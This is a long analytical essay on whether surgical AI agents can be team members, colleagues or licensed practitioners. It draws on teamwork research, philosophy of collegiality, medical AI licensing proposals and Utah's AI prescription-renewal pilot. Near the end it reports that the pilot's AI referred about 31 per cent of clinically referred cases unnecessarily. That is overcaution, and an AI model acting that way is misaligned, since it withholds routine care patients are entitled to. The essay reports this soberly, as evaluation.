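Choosing when to warn is hard. According to Klein and colleagues, an agent that uses a fixed threshold usually speaks up too soon and too often, or too late. STAR, the bowel-stitching robot, relies on such a threshold. A good human assistant uses more context, and might tolerate a large shift early in an easy case but mention a small one near a major vessel.

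Every message also takes up someone's attention. Klein and colleagues therefore say that all team members, machines included, have a duty to keep the effort of coordination low. A surgeon who has to confirm each of 17 steps may start confirming them without looking. It would make more sense for the agent to pause for confirmation only before a cut that can't be reversed.

### Shared awareness and safe boundaries

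Russell Taylor, a medical robotics researcher at Johns Hopkins University, set out conditions for human–robot surgical teams in a 2026 commentary on *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*. He wrote that the team must share situational awareness, communicate clinical intent clearly, and have models of the individual patient that keep the robot's actions within protective boundaries.

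*Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, a study of briefings during operations, divides situational awareness, or knowing what is going on, into perception, understanding and projection. A nurse perceives the surgeon's movement, understands which tissue the surgeon is removing, and projects the next move. In the gallbladder case, everyone could perceive the clip applier moving towards a tube. The nurse doubted what the tube was, and anyone who shared her doubt could foresee the injury. The surgeon's error was in understanding what the tube was, so a clearer view of the moving instrument might not have helped.

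*Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human-Robot Teams* (2025), from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, lists five problems with awareness in mixed teams: it can be late, lost, inaccurate, incomplete or excessive. Excessive awareness causes confusion and fatigue, which is a good argument against a monitor that comments on everything.

Dana Kulić and colleagues add in a later article, summarised in CSIRO's *Human robot alignment* (2026), that teammates need an up-to-date understanding of one another's capabilities and limitations. The hospital fell short of this when it didn't pass on the manufacturer's warning. People may learn over months that a human colleague struggles with a certain kind of case, but new software can change an agent's abilities overnight, so its teammates can't rely on familiarity in the same way.

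Taylor's protective boundaries would work even if the robot understood nothing about its teammates. A model made from the patient's scans could mark the common bile duct and stop the agent from closing a clip near it. That might have prevented the injury, but it would depend on the model placing the duct correctly in swollen tissue that the surgeon had moved since the scan. The agent had already got a similar problem wrong. A boundary from an independent source, such as a scan, would therefore be more useful than one the agent drew from the same video.

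Taylor has also described surgical robots as a partnership. In a briefing reported in Becker's ASC's *Surgery's future gold standard*, he compared them to power steering, because the surgeon and the robot both hold the tool while the robot follows the surgeon's hand. The comparison fits a robot that assists a movement well, but it doesn't fit an agent that has itself chosen the duct. His conditions for shared awareness are meant to make that situation safe.

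### What healthcare workers think

Abrams and colleagues asked 14 healthcare workers in Germany whether a robot could belong to their team. They recruited the workers from hospitals and elderly care homes and interviewed them online, using a flexible list of questions. Two coders sorted the answers into categories. Three participants worked in operating rooms and four in instrument sterilisation, but none was a surgeon. Thirteen had no personal experience with healthcare robots, though one operating-room nurse often worked with da Vinci, which Abrams and colleagues did not count as a healthcare robot.

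The participants largely agreed about what makes a good human team: common goals, reliability, a clear division of work, trust, mutual respect and a good atmosphere. They disagreed about the robot. A nurse thought it would belong once people were used to it and would miss it if it were gone. A geriatric nurse couldn't imagine leaving it out of professional matters, even if it took no part in private conversation. An operating-room nurse with 36 years' experience wanted it to wear her department's colours, because even without emotions "he has to belong to the team".

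Others refused. A man who managed instruments said a member should somehow be a person, and joked that he didn't call the coffee machine a colleague either. The nurse who worked with da Vinci hesitated. He thought he would cross paths with the robot all day, as with human colleagues, but said it would be "just there" and that he would use it. Several participants pointed out that a robot couldn't take coffee breaks or laugh at a story.

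Abrams and colleagues noticed that both supporters and opponents of membership cited work, such as shared tasks and good performance, as a reason for it, and life outside the task as a reason against it. Even people who rejected the idea of a robotic team member tended to say that a robot might become one if it took over more tasks, or more important ones.

They may have been answering two different questions: whether the robot does part of the team's job, and whether people can have the kind of relationship with it that they value at work. Someone could consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second. The functional definition covers only the first question, and the second has more to do with being a colleague.

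Most participants placed the robot below every human in the team. Some called it equal, but nobody imagined it in charge. One woman said a robot would be her equal if it did the same work as she did, but not if it fetched supplies. She also ranked a ventilator above a robot that collects linen, because without the ventilator someone would have to pump air into the patient by hand. Evidently she didn't think importance to the patient was enough to make something a team member, since she didn't count the ventilator as one.

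From these interviews, Abrams and colleagues developed a model with three kinds of group: all-human teams, all-human teams that use robots as tools, and mixed teams in which robots are partners. They define the first two by interdependent work, a common purpose and mutual accountability among the humans. They decline to define mixed teams, arguing that simply replacing "people" with "humans and robots" would not work because ordinary definitions assume that members are human and can therefore joke, sympathise and have lunch together. A robot would have to meet all these unstated assumptions to be an equal member, and nobody yet has a full list of them.

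That is a high standard. An agency nurse who covers one night shift may share no jokes with anyone and miss the Christmas party, but she is still on the team. Abrams and colleagues could answer that she is able to do these things even if she doesn't, but they would then need to explain why an ability she never uses on the shift matters to her place in the team. Some items on the list probably matter for safety. Trust and mutual respect affect whether a nurse speaks up, while coffee seems important mainly because people get to know each other over it.

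The interviews are better evidence of what people mean by a team than of how surgeons would treat an agent. The interviewers asked people to imagine an ideal robot, whether or not engineers could build it, and most pictured help with lifting, fetching or disinfecting. Staff shortages also influenced the answers. One participant said nobody would have thought of robots if there were enough staff. Abrams and colleagues suspect that some of the optimism was *Zweckoptimismus*, German for optimism adopted because it serves a purpose.

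### How well mixed teams perform

If agents were good team members, we might expect humans and agents to do better together. Scheikl, Gyenes and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Assistance in Robotic Surgery through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a simulated part of gallbladder removal that involved no cutting. A gripper lifted the gallbladder to uncover a white target, and an electric hook had to touch the target without hitting the liver or the gallbladder. Each instrument had its own software agent, and the two agents had learned by trial and error over seven million steps, without human partners.

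The three human participants were an expert surgeon, a surgical resident and a medical student. The expert worked alone, switching between instruments, while the resident and the student worked as a pair and then exchanged roles. Each participant also worked with an agent, once on the gripper and once on the hook. Every human or mixed team practised until it stopped improving and then did ten trials, while the two agents together did 500.

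| Who controlled the instruments | Average time | Average steps with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 19.8 seconds | 19.8 |
| Resident and student | 13.2 to 14.2 seconds | 4.9 to 14.1 |
| Human on the hook, agent on the gripper | 7.3 to 10.1 seconds | 1.1 to 7.8 |
| Human on the gripper, agent on the hook | 5.1 to 5.7 seconds | 0.1 to 2.1 |
| Two agents | 5.3 seconds | 0.4 |

Each collision figure is the sum of the averages for each kind of collision. A step lasts a thirtieth of a second. The human and mixed teams succeeded in every trial, and the agents alone succeeded in 99.8 per cent.

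The mixed teams were clearly faster than the human teams. But the humans steered with game controllers and had trouble judging depth, while the agents had trained on this exact task with a reward for finishing quickly. Mixed teams in which the agent controlled the hook were about as fast as the two agents on their own, so the human partner added little speed. The result doesn't show what a human would add in a patient with unusual anatomy.

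The collision numbers are much less reliable. One mixed team averaged 7.8 steps of contact between the hook and the liver over ten trials, with a standard deviation of 23.4. A deviation exactly three times the average almost certainly means that one trial produced all the contact. The expert's figures for each kind of collision show the same pattern. A single slip with a game controller could therefore change the ranking.

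The practice trials are more informative about teamwork. Although both agents belonged to successful teams, the one on the gripper coped well with humans of different skill, while the one on the hook sometimes couldn't recover when its human partner did something unexpected. Scheikl and colleagues suggest that the gripper agent had met a wide range of partner behaviour in training, whereas the hook agent learned mostly after the gripper had become competent. On the functional definition, how an agent copes with awkward partners is better evidence of membership than its speed with a cooperative one.

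The training method also shows that these agents were far from having interlocking intentions. Each agent treated its partner as part of its environment, much like the tissue. Each had its own reward, plus a shared bonus for finishing, because early attempts to give both agents the same reward had failed. The two learned to coordinate anyway. Someone who holds the functional definition can take this as evidence that coordination doesn't require shared intentions, while a follower of Bratman will say it shows why coordination isn't enough for a team.

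Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, reviewed 32 studies of autonomous surgical assistants, including the one by Scheikl and colleagues. About 70 per cent concerned guiding the camera, and the rest handling tissue or instruments. Many reported less effort for the surgeon or shorter times. In one study with ten participants, a camera that adapted to the phase of the task reduced the time by about 25 per cent. In another, automatic needle handling shortened suturing by 20 per cent. A third found no real change in total time, but the instruments spent less time out of view, and less experienced surgeons benefited more.

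None of the 32 studies took place in patients. Most used artificial models of the body, and the others used simulations or tissue outside the body. Colan and colleagues required studies to report effects on human experience or performance but not to include a comparison group, so the review can't show whether a surgeon and an agent do better together than either does alone. It does identify a problem that a functional account of teams would predict. Matching the assistant to the individual surgeon's preferences, which a scrub nurse learns as part of the job, was a challenge in 20 of the studies.

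The broadest evidence on whether a human and an AI together outperform the better of the two comes from outside surgery. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in which people and AI systems worked on a task separately and together. On average, the combinations did worse than the better partner alone. They tended to do better than the human alone when the human was the stronger partner, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was, probably because people were poor at deciding when to defer to it. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making a decision, as choosing which duct to clip also does.

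These experiments predate the current generation of models, and most of the tasks had little in common with an operation. Still, they are a reason not to assume that human supervision combines the strengths of human and machine. In the gallbladder case, the nurse saw the problem, but the team failed because the surgeon sided with the agent, which was wrong.

Laboratory studies of pairs also leave out most of the people in an operating room. For *The Choreography of Care* (2026), Jasper Vermeulen and colleagues spent more than 80 hours in hospital observing joint replacements with Mako, a robotic arm that the surgeon guides. They watched 15 operations and held ten interviews. According to the Australian Cobotics Centre, they found a "multi-actor choreography" of surgeons, nurses, robot specialists and the robot, in which people relied on unspoken cues and negotiated who was responsible for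 what. An agent that works perfectly with one surgeon could still disrupt the team's coordination, for example by needing a new instrument while the nurse is counting swabs.

A change in performance matters to the case for calling an agent a team member when it happens because the agent and the people adapt to each other. Even a large improvement wouldn't prove membership by itself, since better scissors also improve an operation, and a new trainee may slow one down while belonging fully to the team. To find out whether adaptation caused the change, researchers would have to vary the partners, introduce surprises and record who adjusted.

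### Whether the word "teammate" changes anything

Calling an agent a teammate could change how people behave even if the description is wrong. Shneiderman expects this to cause harm, as do Groom and Nass, while supporters of the term hope it will lead staff to communicate more and pay closer attention to the agent's actions.

James Walliser and colleagues (2019) ran two experiments on people working with software. In the first, people who regarded the software as a teammate instead of a tool felt and behaved more like members of a team, but their work was no better. In the second, participants first set goals with their partner and clarified each other's roles, which improved performance as well. For a hospital, a briefing on what the agent will do and when it is likely to fail therefore seems more useful than calling it a team member.

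The healthcare workers Abrams and colleagues interviewed had similar doubts about names. One thought a human name would make the robot easier to see as a colleague and to mention in front of patients. Another was willing to call it Paul but said it would still be "the device Paul".

Thinking of the agent as a teammate could make staff better or worse at catching its errors. A nurse who sees it that way might watch it as she watches a trainee, or trust it as she trusts a surgeon she has known for years. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same agent, called a teammate in only one, having it reach for the wrong duct in a few cases, and counting how often each group stopped it in time. It should also include cases in which the agent is right but looks wrong, because a team that stopped every movement would catch all the errors without being able to complete the operation.

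## The case for and against calling the agent a colleague

Staff can call an agent a team member because it does part of the team's work. Calling it a colleague claims more, because colleagues have some kind of equal standing and reasons to help each other that strangers don't have.

In *Collegial Relationships*, the philosophers Betzler and Löschke (2021) reserve the word "colleague" for peers, so a boss and a subordinate can belong to one team without being colleagues. They also note that "colleague" has an adjective, "collegial", which describes how colleagues should treat each other, while "co-worker" and "employee" have no equivalent. A surgeon who never helps a partner may keep the job for years and still be uncollegial.

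### Who counts as a colleague

Under one definition, two people are colleagues if they share at least two of three things: the same kind of work, the same institution or purpose, and the same status or level of responsibility. Sharing only one is usually not enough. For example, a company's chief executive and its janitor have the same employer, but few people would call them colleagues.

Two gallbladder surgeons at one hospital share all three. A surgeon and a scrub nurse share the hospital, but whether they share a kind of work depends on how broadly one describes it, since both look after patients in the operating room but only the surgeon dissects.

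The agent meets two of this test's three conditions, which is enough to pass. It does surgeons' work when it clips and cuts a duct, and it does so for the same purpose, at least if a purpose that people gave it counts. It fails the third condition because it has no status or responsibility of its own. The result probably reveals more about the definition than about the agent, because Betzler and Löschke wrote the definition for people, who have some standing regardless of their work. *Rethinking Remote Work, Automated Technologies, Meaningful Work and the Future of Work*, which also asks whether people can have collegial relationships with robots, treats all three conditions as necessary, so the agent fails under that reading.

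The philosophers Friedemann Bieber and Charlotte Unruh think the definition needs revising even for humans. In *Collegial Relationships and the Non-Monetary Goods of Work* (2025), they imagine Aneesha, a young philosopher who has changed universities and introduces Martin at a party as her former colleague. She isn't misusing the word "former", even though the two still share a kind of work, a purpose and a status, because they no longer share an institution. Bieber and Unruh therefore treat institution and purpose as separate features. People who share all four features are colleagues in the narrow sense, and those who share two or three are colleagues in the broad sense. The agent could be a colleague in the broad sense at most.

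These arguments don't settle whether anyone can have a good relationship with the agent. Two people can be colleagues without ever having met, as Betzler and Löschke point out, but a collegial relationship requires them to deal with each other over time. The dispute about robots is mainly about what people gain from such a relationship.

### Solidarity and recognition

Betzler and Löschke name two goods that colleagues can give each other. One is *collegial solidarity*, which is help with work from someone who shares that work. In their example, Bertha covers Albert's shift when he has to take his sick child to hospital, which only someone with the same job and employer could do. Solidarity can be worth something even when it achieves nothing, because the helper adopts another person's goals as their own. But someone who always offers help and can never provide it isn't a good colleague,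 so competence is also part of collegiality, and this supports calling a reliable machine a colleague.

*Collegial recognition* is informed appreciation of someone's work and of what it is like to do it. Betzler and Löschke's example is Doris, an academic whose paper a journal rejects after several rounds of revision. Her husband Eric knows she is miserable, because she has told him. Her colleague Christine understands why, probably because the same thing has happened to her. Christine can also tell Doris that the journal is known for nepotism, and Doris has more reason to believe Christine about this than Eric.

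Juri Viehoff, another philosopher, gives a surgical team as an example of what he calls productive solidarity, in which people who make something together see one another's contributions as essential. In *AI Agents and Solidarity at Work* (2025), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, he argues that AI can't take part in this because it has no needs, intentions or feelings, and so can't affirm anyone's effort or share in their success. He also describes labour solidarity, in which workers stand together against an employer. An agent owned by a hospital can't, for example, join the nurses there in a campaign for safer staffing.

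### The argument that a robot can be a good colleague

Some people already treat robots as comrades. The magazine Sapiens describes how American troops in Iraq gave Boomer, a robot blown apart by a roadside bomb, a funeral with a 21-gun salute, a Bronze Star and a Purple Heart. Abrams and colleagues mention a milder example from a 1998 study, in which hospital staff greeted and thanked a robot and dressed it up for Halloween.

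Nyholm and Smids (2020), in *Can a Robot Be a Good Colleague?*, ask whether people who treat robots this way are making a mistake. Their argument has three premises and a fairly modest conclusion:

1. Being a good colleague is an ideal with many parts.
2. Robots can meet many of the usual criteria, as far as behaviour goes.
3. The inner lives of colleagues matter less to us than those of friends and lovers.
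4. It is therefore easier for a robot to be a good colleague than a good friend or partner.

For the first premise, Nyholm and Smids list criteria for being a good colleague, which Pär Segerdahl paraphrases on The Ethics Blog. A good colleague works well with others towards goals, chats to help keep work pleasant, treats people with respect, doesn't bully them, and supports them when they need it. A good colleague also learns along with the others, turns up reliably, adapts to how people are doing, shares values about the work and perhaps socialises a little. Nyholm and Smids don't claim the list is complete.

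The second premise is plausible for much of this list. SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, can't chat, but a hospital could add a language model that can, and that model would never lose its temper with a trainee. Segerdahl suggests that developers could treat the criteria as a specification, much as a grocery store manager once advertised for someone who "likes people", in quotation marks. The manager wanted an employee who acted that way and didn't much mind whether the feeling was real. Segerdahl worries that people will eventually forget the quotation marks and take the behaviour for the real thing.

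The argument then depends on the third premise, and it is true that we care less about a colleague's feelings than a friend's. A surgeon can work happily for years with an anaesthetist without knowing what the anaesthetist privately feels. Nyholm also thinks robots can't create the intimate connections that friends do, because they have no emotions, according to Utrecht University's *Can humans be friends with a robot?* But we can care less about a colleague's feelings and still care about them quite a lot. If a surgeon discovered that a partner of twenty years had never felt anything when a patient died, and had only learned what to say, the surgeon would have lost something even though the partner's conduct was as good as before.

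Boomer is weak evidence for the argument as well. Because it was remote-controlled, the troops' affection can't have depended on it making decisions. People get attached to machines that do nothing by themselves, so attachment is a poor guide to whether a machine is a colleague.

### What Bieber and Unruh think an agent can't give

Bieber and Unruh (2025), in *The Potential and Limitations of Artificial Colleagues*, reply directly to Nyholm and Smids. They accept the phrase "artificial colleague" for any AI-based agent that plans, acts and interacts with workers, but deny that such agents can provide everything people get from human colleagues. They distinguish three kinds of collegial relationship and also identify benefits to society as a whole.

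| Source of value | What people get from it | What an agent can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Professional relationship | Solidarity and recognition | Useful help and feedback, without sacrifice or first-hand understanding |
| Collegial friendship | Emotional support, and appreciation of someone as a particular person | Comforting conversation that simulates concern |
| Collaborative relationship | Shared achievement and shared experience | Perhaps the achievement, but little of the experience |
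| Effects on society | Empowerment and social cohesion | Training in social skills, but no contact with other citizens |

The first kind comes from Betzler and Löschke, and the second from the philosopher Philip Mlonyeni, who objected that their account leaves out colleagues who are also friends. Bieber and Unruh add the third and give a surgical procedure as an example, since the people performing one are jointly committed to a result and each acts because of that commitment.

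They trace the agent's limits to three things it lacks. It has no robust autonomy: it may choose how to do a task, but it can't decide to resign or change career. It has no inner life, in the sense of lasting experiences that it reflects on. It also isn't the moral or political equal of the people around it.

Solidarity often means setting aside one's own plans for someone else's, and an agent has no plans of its own. Recognition relies on knowing from experience how hard the work is, but what is hard for a person may be easy for a machine, and vice versa. An agent could learn from data that inflamed gallbladders frustrate surgeons without ever having felt that frustration. Friendship requires that the other person really cares. Bieber and Unruh cite *The Truman Show*, a film whose hero discovers that his friends are actors and has reason to be upset however well they played their parts.

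They are most generous to the agent on shared achievement. Succeeding together is valuable partly because coordinating is difficult. They think an agent might make coordination easier in some cases, leaving less to be proud of, and bring new difficulties in others, such as learning when to distrust it.

The benefits to society are less familiar. Bieber and Unruh use *empowerment* to mean that people at work practise skills they need as citizens, such as making a case, compromising and pursuing a goal with others. They use *social cohesion* to mean that work brings together people who would otherwise never meet. An operating room does this rather well, since its surgeon, nurse and porter may vote differently and live in different parts of town. An agent could coach staff in negotiation or in controlling their anger, but they would then be training for relationships with equals instead of having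 them. The agent would be acting as an instructor, which it could do just as well in a classroom.

Bieber and Unruh admit they can't prove that AI systems feel nothing, but add that nobody can prove it about rocks or paintings either. That comparison is too hasty because AI systems, unlike rocks, can discuss feelings. However, a program trained on human writing would be expected to do so whether or not it had any.

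They also consider far more advanced systems, with real autonomy and inner lives. They concede that such an agent could feel genuine empathy and sacrifice its own interests, but doubt that it could provide all the goods, because its life would be so unlike ours. It might sense radiation, lack taste and smell, or occupy several bodies at once. They find it hard to say whether working with such an agent would produce cohesion if it also had equal political standing, because nobody knows what the political community would look like.

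This part of their case is weaker. They acknowledge that sniffer dogs can give some emotional support, although a dog's experience is very different from a handler's. Recognition also depends specifically on experience of the work. An agent that could feel and had spent ten years removing gallbladders might understand a surgeon's bad day better than the surgeon's husband does, whatever else it could sense.

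### How Nyholm and Smids could answer

Nyholm had moved some way towards his critics' position before their article appeared. As Bieber and Unruh report, he argued in a chapter of *AI and the Future of Creative Work* (2023) that robots can't show solidarity or give recognition, the two goods with which Betzler and Löschke began. He held that solidarity requires understanding and emotional capacities that robots lack, and that recognising a good baker or professor requires knowing what it takes to be one.

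In *AI, Robot Co-workers and Humans* (2024), he settled for the claim that robots could be good colleagues to some extent, "perhaps only a very limited degree". Bieber and Unruh accept this but think it leaves out something important. In their view, an unfriendly human colleague could become friendlier, but current agents can't come to care, however well they perform.

Nyholm and Smids could better answer that most people don't expect the complete set of goods from any one colleague. A surgeon may get shared achievement from the anaesthetist, advice from a senior partner and sympathy from a nurse. They could ask why a reserved machine can't be a good colleague if an anaesthetist who never discusses feelings can. The philosopher John Danaher divides friendship in a similar way. According to *Are friends electric?*, he follows Aristotle in separating friends who admire and wish each other well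 from those who are only useful or pleasant. An agent could be a useful and pleasant colleague in the same limited sense. Danaher goes further and holds that consistent behaviour is our only evidence of friendship, even with humans, so a robot that behaved the right way could be a friend of the best kind.

Bieber and Unruh reject that last step, and they seem right to. Behaviour may be our only evidence of what a friend feels, but we still treat the feelings as something beyond the behaviour. The answer about reserved colleagues is harder to dismiss, but it relies on the anaesthetist being a person, who presumably has feelings about the work and whom others can let down or treat unfairly. Without that, only reliable help remains, which "team member" already describes. Hospitals therefore have a good reason not to call current agents colleagues, since staff would expect a relationship that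 the agents can't take part in.

### Four things surgeons ask of each other

When a patient dies during an operation, the surgeon may need the kind of comfort Christine gave Doris. Part of that comfort was an informed judgement. An agent that had followed the operation might be well placed to tell the surgeon that nobody could have stopped the bleeding, provided its makers hadn't trained it to be soothing. But the surgeon also wants to hear from someone who has lost a patient, and an agent can't provide that through its behaviour alone.

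Admitting a mistake at a case review also serves two purposes. The first is to help establish what happened, and for this the agent's behaviour is enough. Its log may be better than a surgeon's memory, and it has no reputation to protect, although its manufacturer does. The second is to show juniors that a person can admit a mistake and still be respected. When a senior surgeon tells them that she cut the wrong duct, juniors can learn something about their own position from her example because she had something to lose. They couldn't learn this from the same admission by an agent, so the second purpose requires more than behaviour.

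Teaching a trainee comes closer to what Nyholm and Smids have in mind. An agent that demonstrated clipping, watched the trainee try it and corrected the angle of the wrist could teach technique excellently without feeling anything. It would be an instructor rather than a peer, but so is the surgeon who normally teaches. Trainees also learn how to disagree with an impatient senior, and how to respond when a nurse disagrees with them. *Artefacts of Change* raises the worry that people who bond with robots may not develop moral skills they would otherwise learn from relationships with humans. That worry is about emotional bonds, so it would be a stretch to apply it to an hour of clipping practice. It applies better to a trainee who learns mostly from a machine that never takes offence.

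When a partner is tired, what matters most is that someone competent does the work, so behaving like a colleague is very nearly enough. Unlike Bertha, who gives up her evening, an agent gives up nothing, but Albert's patients are equally well cared for, and he may even prefer not to owe anyone a favour. The practical difficulty is that a level 3 agent still needs close supervision, which a tired surgeon is bad at, so the surgeon can't go home to rest even if the agent does the manual work.

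### Priority for relationships between humans

Bieber and Unruh derive the *Principle of Strict Priority of Human Collegial Relationships* from the limits of artificial colleagues. Under this principle, when policymakers consider how a proposal would affect collegial relationships, they must give strict priority to people's opportunities to have valuable relationships with human colleagues. The principle is for governments that regulate workplaces and for industry leaders who set common standards. They don't present it as a moral duty of each manager or as a law.

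Suppose a health authority is deciding whether hospitals may replace the human assistant at night-time operations with an agent. Under the principle, it can't argue that the agent's company will make up for the loss of the assistant's. But the principle covers only the part of the decision that concerns collegial relationships, so the authority may still approve the change because patients would wait less or because there are no assistants to hire. Bieber and Unruh acknowledge such benefits, and also that human colleagues can be biased or bullying.

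Even within that part, "strict", taken literally, means that the smallest loss of human contact outweighs any amount of useful support from agents. Bieber and Unruh accept that this support has some value, so they would need a further argument to show that it can never outweigh such a loss. An ordinary presumption in favour of human relationships would fit their evidence better. That evidence is reasonable, if thin. They cite research from 2022 in which people found working with other people more meaningful and motivating than working with machines.

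Bieber and Unruh's other warning, that an agent can change how humans treat each other, may matter more to a hospital that keeps all its staff. They describe two ways this could happen. In the first, managers use agents to monitor workers, who stop chatting and complaining to each other for fear of the consequences. The flight recorder that Shneiderman wants in every robot could have this effect if it stored conversation as well as the robot's actions. Investigators need to know what the agent detected, and perhaps what the nurse said about the duct, but not her opinion of the rota.

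In the second, nobody is spying and the agents behave perfectly. They set a standard that no human can match, and people start to find each other emotional and tiresome. The gallbladder case could easily begin this way. If the agent had been right about the duct in the previous two hundred operations, a nurse who questioned it would seem to be interrupting. When the surgeon sides with the agent, the nurse learns that her word counts for less than the agent's, which may affect whether she speaks up next time.

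## Whether an agent can hold a clinical role

A hospital has to decide what an agent may do to patients, whether or not it calls the agent a colleague. For people, it decides this through clinical roles. A clinical role is a recognised position that allows its holder to perform certain acts on patients and makes the holder answerable for doing them properly. Even a skilled person holds a role only if someone else has checked the skill, granted permission and can withdraw it.

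An American doctor first needs a state licence, which requires a medical degree, national examinations and usually at least a year of supervised work after graduating. The licence doesn't name a speciality, so state licensing alone would allow a psychiatrist to remove a gallbladder. Hospitals prevent this by requiring *privileges*, which are permissions to perform named procedures in that hospital. A surgeon applying for privileges has already spent years operating under supervision as a trainee. A committee reviews the surgeon's training and record, often has an experienced surgeon watch the first few cases, and can restrict the privileges later.

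An agent would have trouble getting a medical licence. Language models have been passing versions of the written examinations since 2023, but SRT-H, the laboratory gallbladder robot, couldn't answer any of the questions. A pass is also weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a person, because a person who passes almost certainly knows a good deal that wasn't in the examination and has also spent years on hospital wards.

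Privileges suit an agent much better because they already cover one procedure at a time. A hospital could permit the gallbladder agent to clip and cut the cystic duct, with a surgeon watching, in patients without severe inflammation. In the gallbladder case, a committee granting these privileges would have had a reason to read the manufacturer's warning and would have had to decide whether to restrict them. The surgeon would have learned of any restriction before the operation. Hospitals also have a legal reason to make these decisions carefully, since patients can sue them for granting privileges carelessly.

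### Proposals to license AI

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) propose licensing generative AI in much the way states license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They argue that the current rules fit it poorly. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks, whereas generative AI can do many things, and one company may build the underlying model while another adapts it and a third adds features. The table summarizes the parallels with clinician licensing from *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, a post from Penn LDI, the health policy institute where Bressman is a fellow.

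| Step | For a person | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the licence | Degree, national examinations and supervised clinical training | Tests of each competence, then a supervised pilot in an accredited health system |
| Scope of practice | Which services, for which patients, with how much supervision | Which functions, for which patients, with how much autonomy |
| Hospital privileges | The hospital permits named procedures, reviews outcomes and can suspend the clinician | An AI committee sets local privileges, monitors quality and can switch the model off |
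| Continuing checks | Further education and periodic assessment | Updated tests every year and performance data for the licensing board |
| Discipline | Fines, retraining, suspension or loss of the licence | Probation, compulsory software changes, suspension or loss of the licence |

The FDA would still assess products before they reached the market, so developers wouldn't have to apply to 50 states. State medical boards could handle discipline, with a federal body to keep their standards consistent.

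Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent* reports that Alon Bergman, Ezekiel Emanuel and Robert Wachter have endorsed the licensing approach. They think it matters most for systems that set their own goals, plan the steps and carry them out unsupervised. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025), an editorial published with the original proposal, is friendly but more cautious. It calls the proposal "a clever thought experiment" and says that existing rules can adequately cover many single-purpose tools. A robot that only clips and cuts two tubes has a single, narrow purpose, so it may need FDA clearance and hospital privileges but no licence. An agent that advised on the whole operation would be a better candidate for a licence.

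The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress that January, would take a more direct route by letting an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. Bressman and colleagues describe this as prescribing without human sign-off, but the state would have to authorise the system and the FDA would have to approve or clear it. The bill covers only prescriptions and would not allow an AI system to perform surgery.

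A licence also gives the state some power over its holder, who could lose it. That threat wouldn't deter an agent, as Bryson argues about punishment. The proposed penalties reflect this, since a board could fine a doctor but not an AI system. If a licence requires a holder who can be disciplined, an agent can't hold one in the full sense.

That doesn't defeat the proposal, because states already license hospitals and pharmacies, where the threat of losing a licence works on the people who own and run them. An agent's licence could work the same way, more like a pharmacy's than a doctor's, if losing it cost the developer a great deal of money. It would also cover every copy of the agent, so suspending it could protect far more patients than suspending one surgeon. But a board might hesitate, because hundreds of hospitals could be without the agent the next morning.

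The proposal is less convincing about who is liable for mistakes. According to Penn LDI, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable when the AI had a restricted licence or performed higher-risk functions, and developers would become liable as it gained autonomy. Cutting a duct is high-risk, so the surgeon and the hospital would be liable even though only the developer can change the software. Rittenberg and colleagues consider responsibility unresolved and doubt that medical boards have the expertise to judge AI.

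### Utah's experiment with prescriptions

Since January 2026, an AI system made by Doctronic has been renewing prescriptions in Utah, a task the law reserves for licensed people. The results can't be used to judge whether an agent could safely perform surgery, but the case shows what a state puts in place of a licence.

*Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (Healthesystems, 2026) describes a chatbot that renews prescriptions. The patient uploads an identity document and a selfie and pays four dollars. The chatbot asks about the patient's medical history and looks for an existing prescription in a pharmacy database. It then either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change the treatment, and none of the roughly 190 drugs on its list are controlled substances.

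The legal arrangement is a promise not to enforce certain rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, committed the state's licensing division not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice for 12 months, provided the company kept to the terms. Either the office or the company can end it at any time. Eric Bressman told ABC News in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that this amounts to "giving something that is not human a medical license". The state rejects that description. It is formally right, but the practical difference is small for this one task.

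In the agreement, the division also promised not to discipline a doctor simply for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI handled, if the doctor relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. This promise fits poorly with the assurance in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* that there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order". The assurance is reasonable while a doctor still reviews each renewal, but once the AI sends renewals by itself, the named doctor may have done nothing that the division would discipline. Patients keep the right to sue, and the company must insure itself. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Doctronic has done so. But lawsuits compensate patients after they are harmed and don't replace professional discipline, which can stop a careless prescriber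 from harming someone else.

The contract set out three phases of human checking. Doctors would review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors would review every decision afterwards, and from then on they would check 5 to 10 per cent each month. The office later made the first phase stricter. The AI now needs 250 renewals within each group of drugs, rather than 250 in total, and the office must approve each group's move to the next phase.

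Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The results for the first five months were as follows:

- The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases.
- The first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them.
- Either the first or a second doctor agreed with 97 per cent.
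- When the AI referred a case to a doctor for clinical reasons, reviewers thought it was right to do so 69 per cent of the time and overly cautious the other 31 per cent.

The 97 per cent agreement rate is less impressive than it looks. The second doctor saw only cases in which the first had asked for more information, so a second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. Nobody reviewed the approved renewals a second time. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah makes the fairer comparison that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. But agreement between doctors and the AI doesn't show that patients stayed well.

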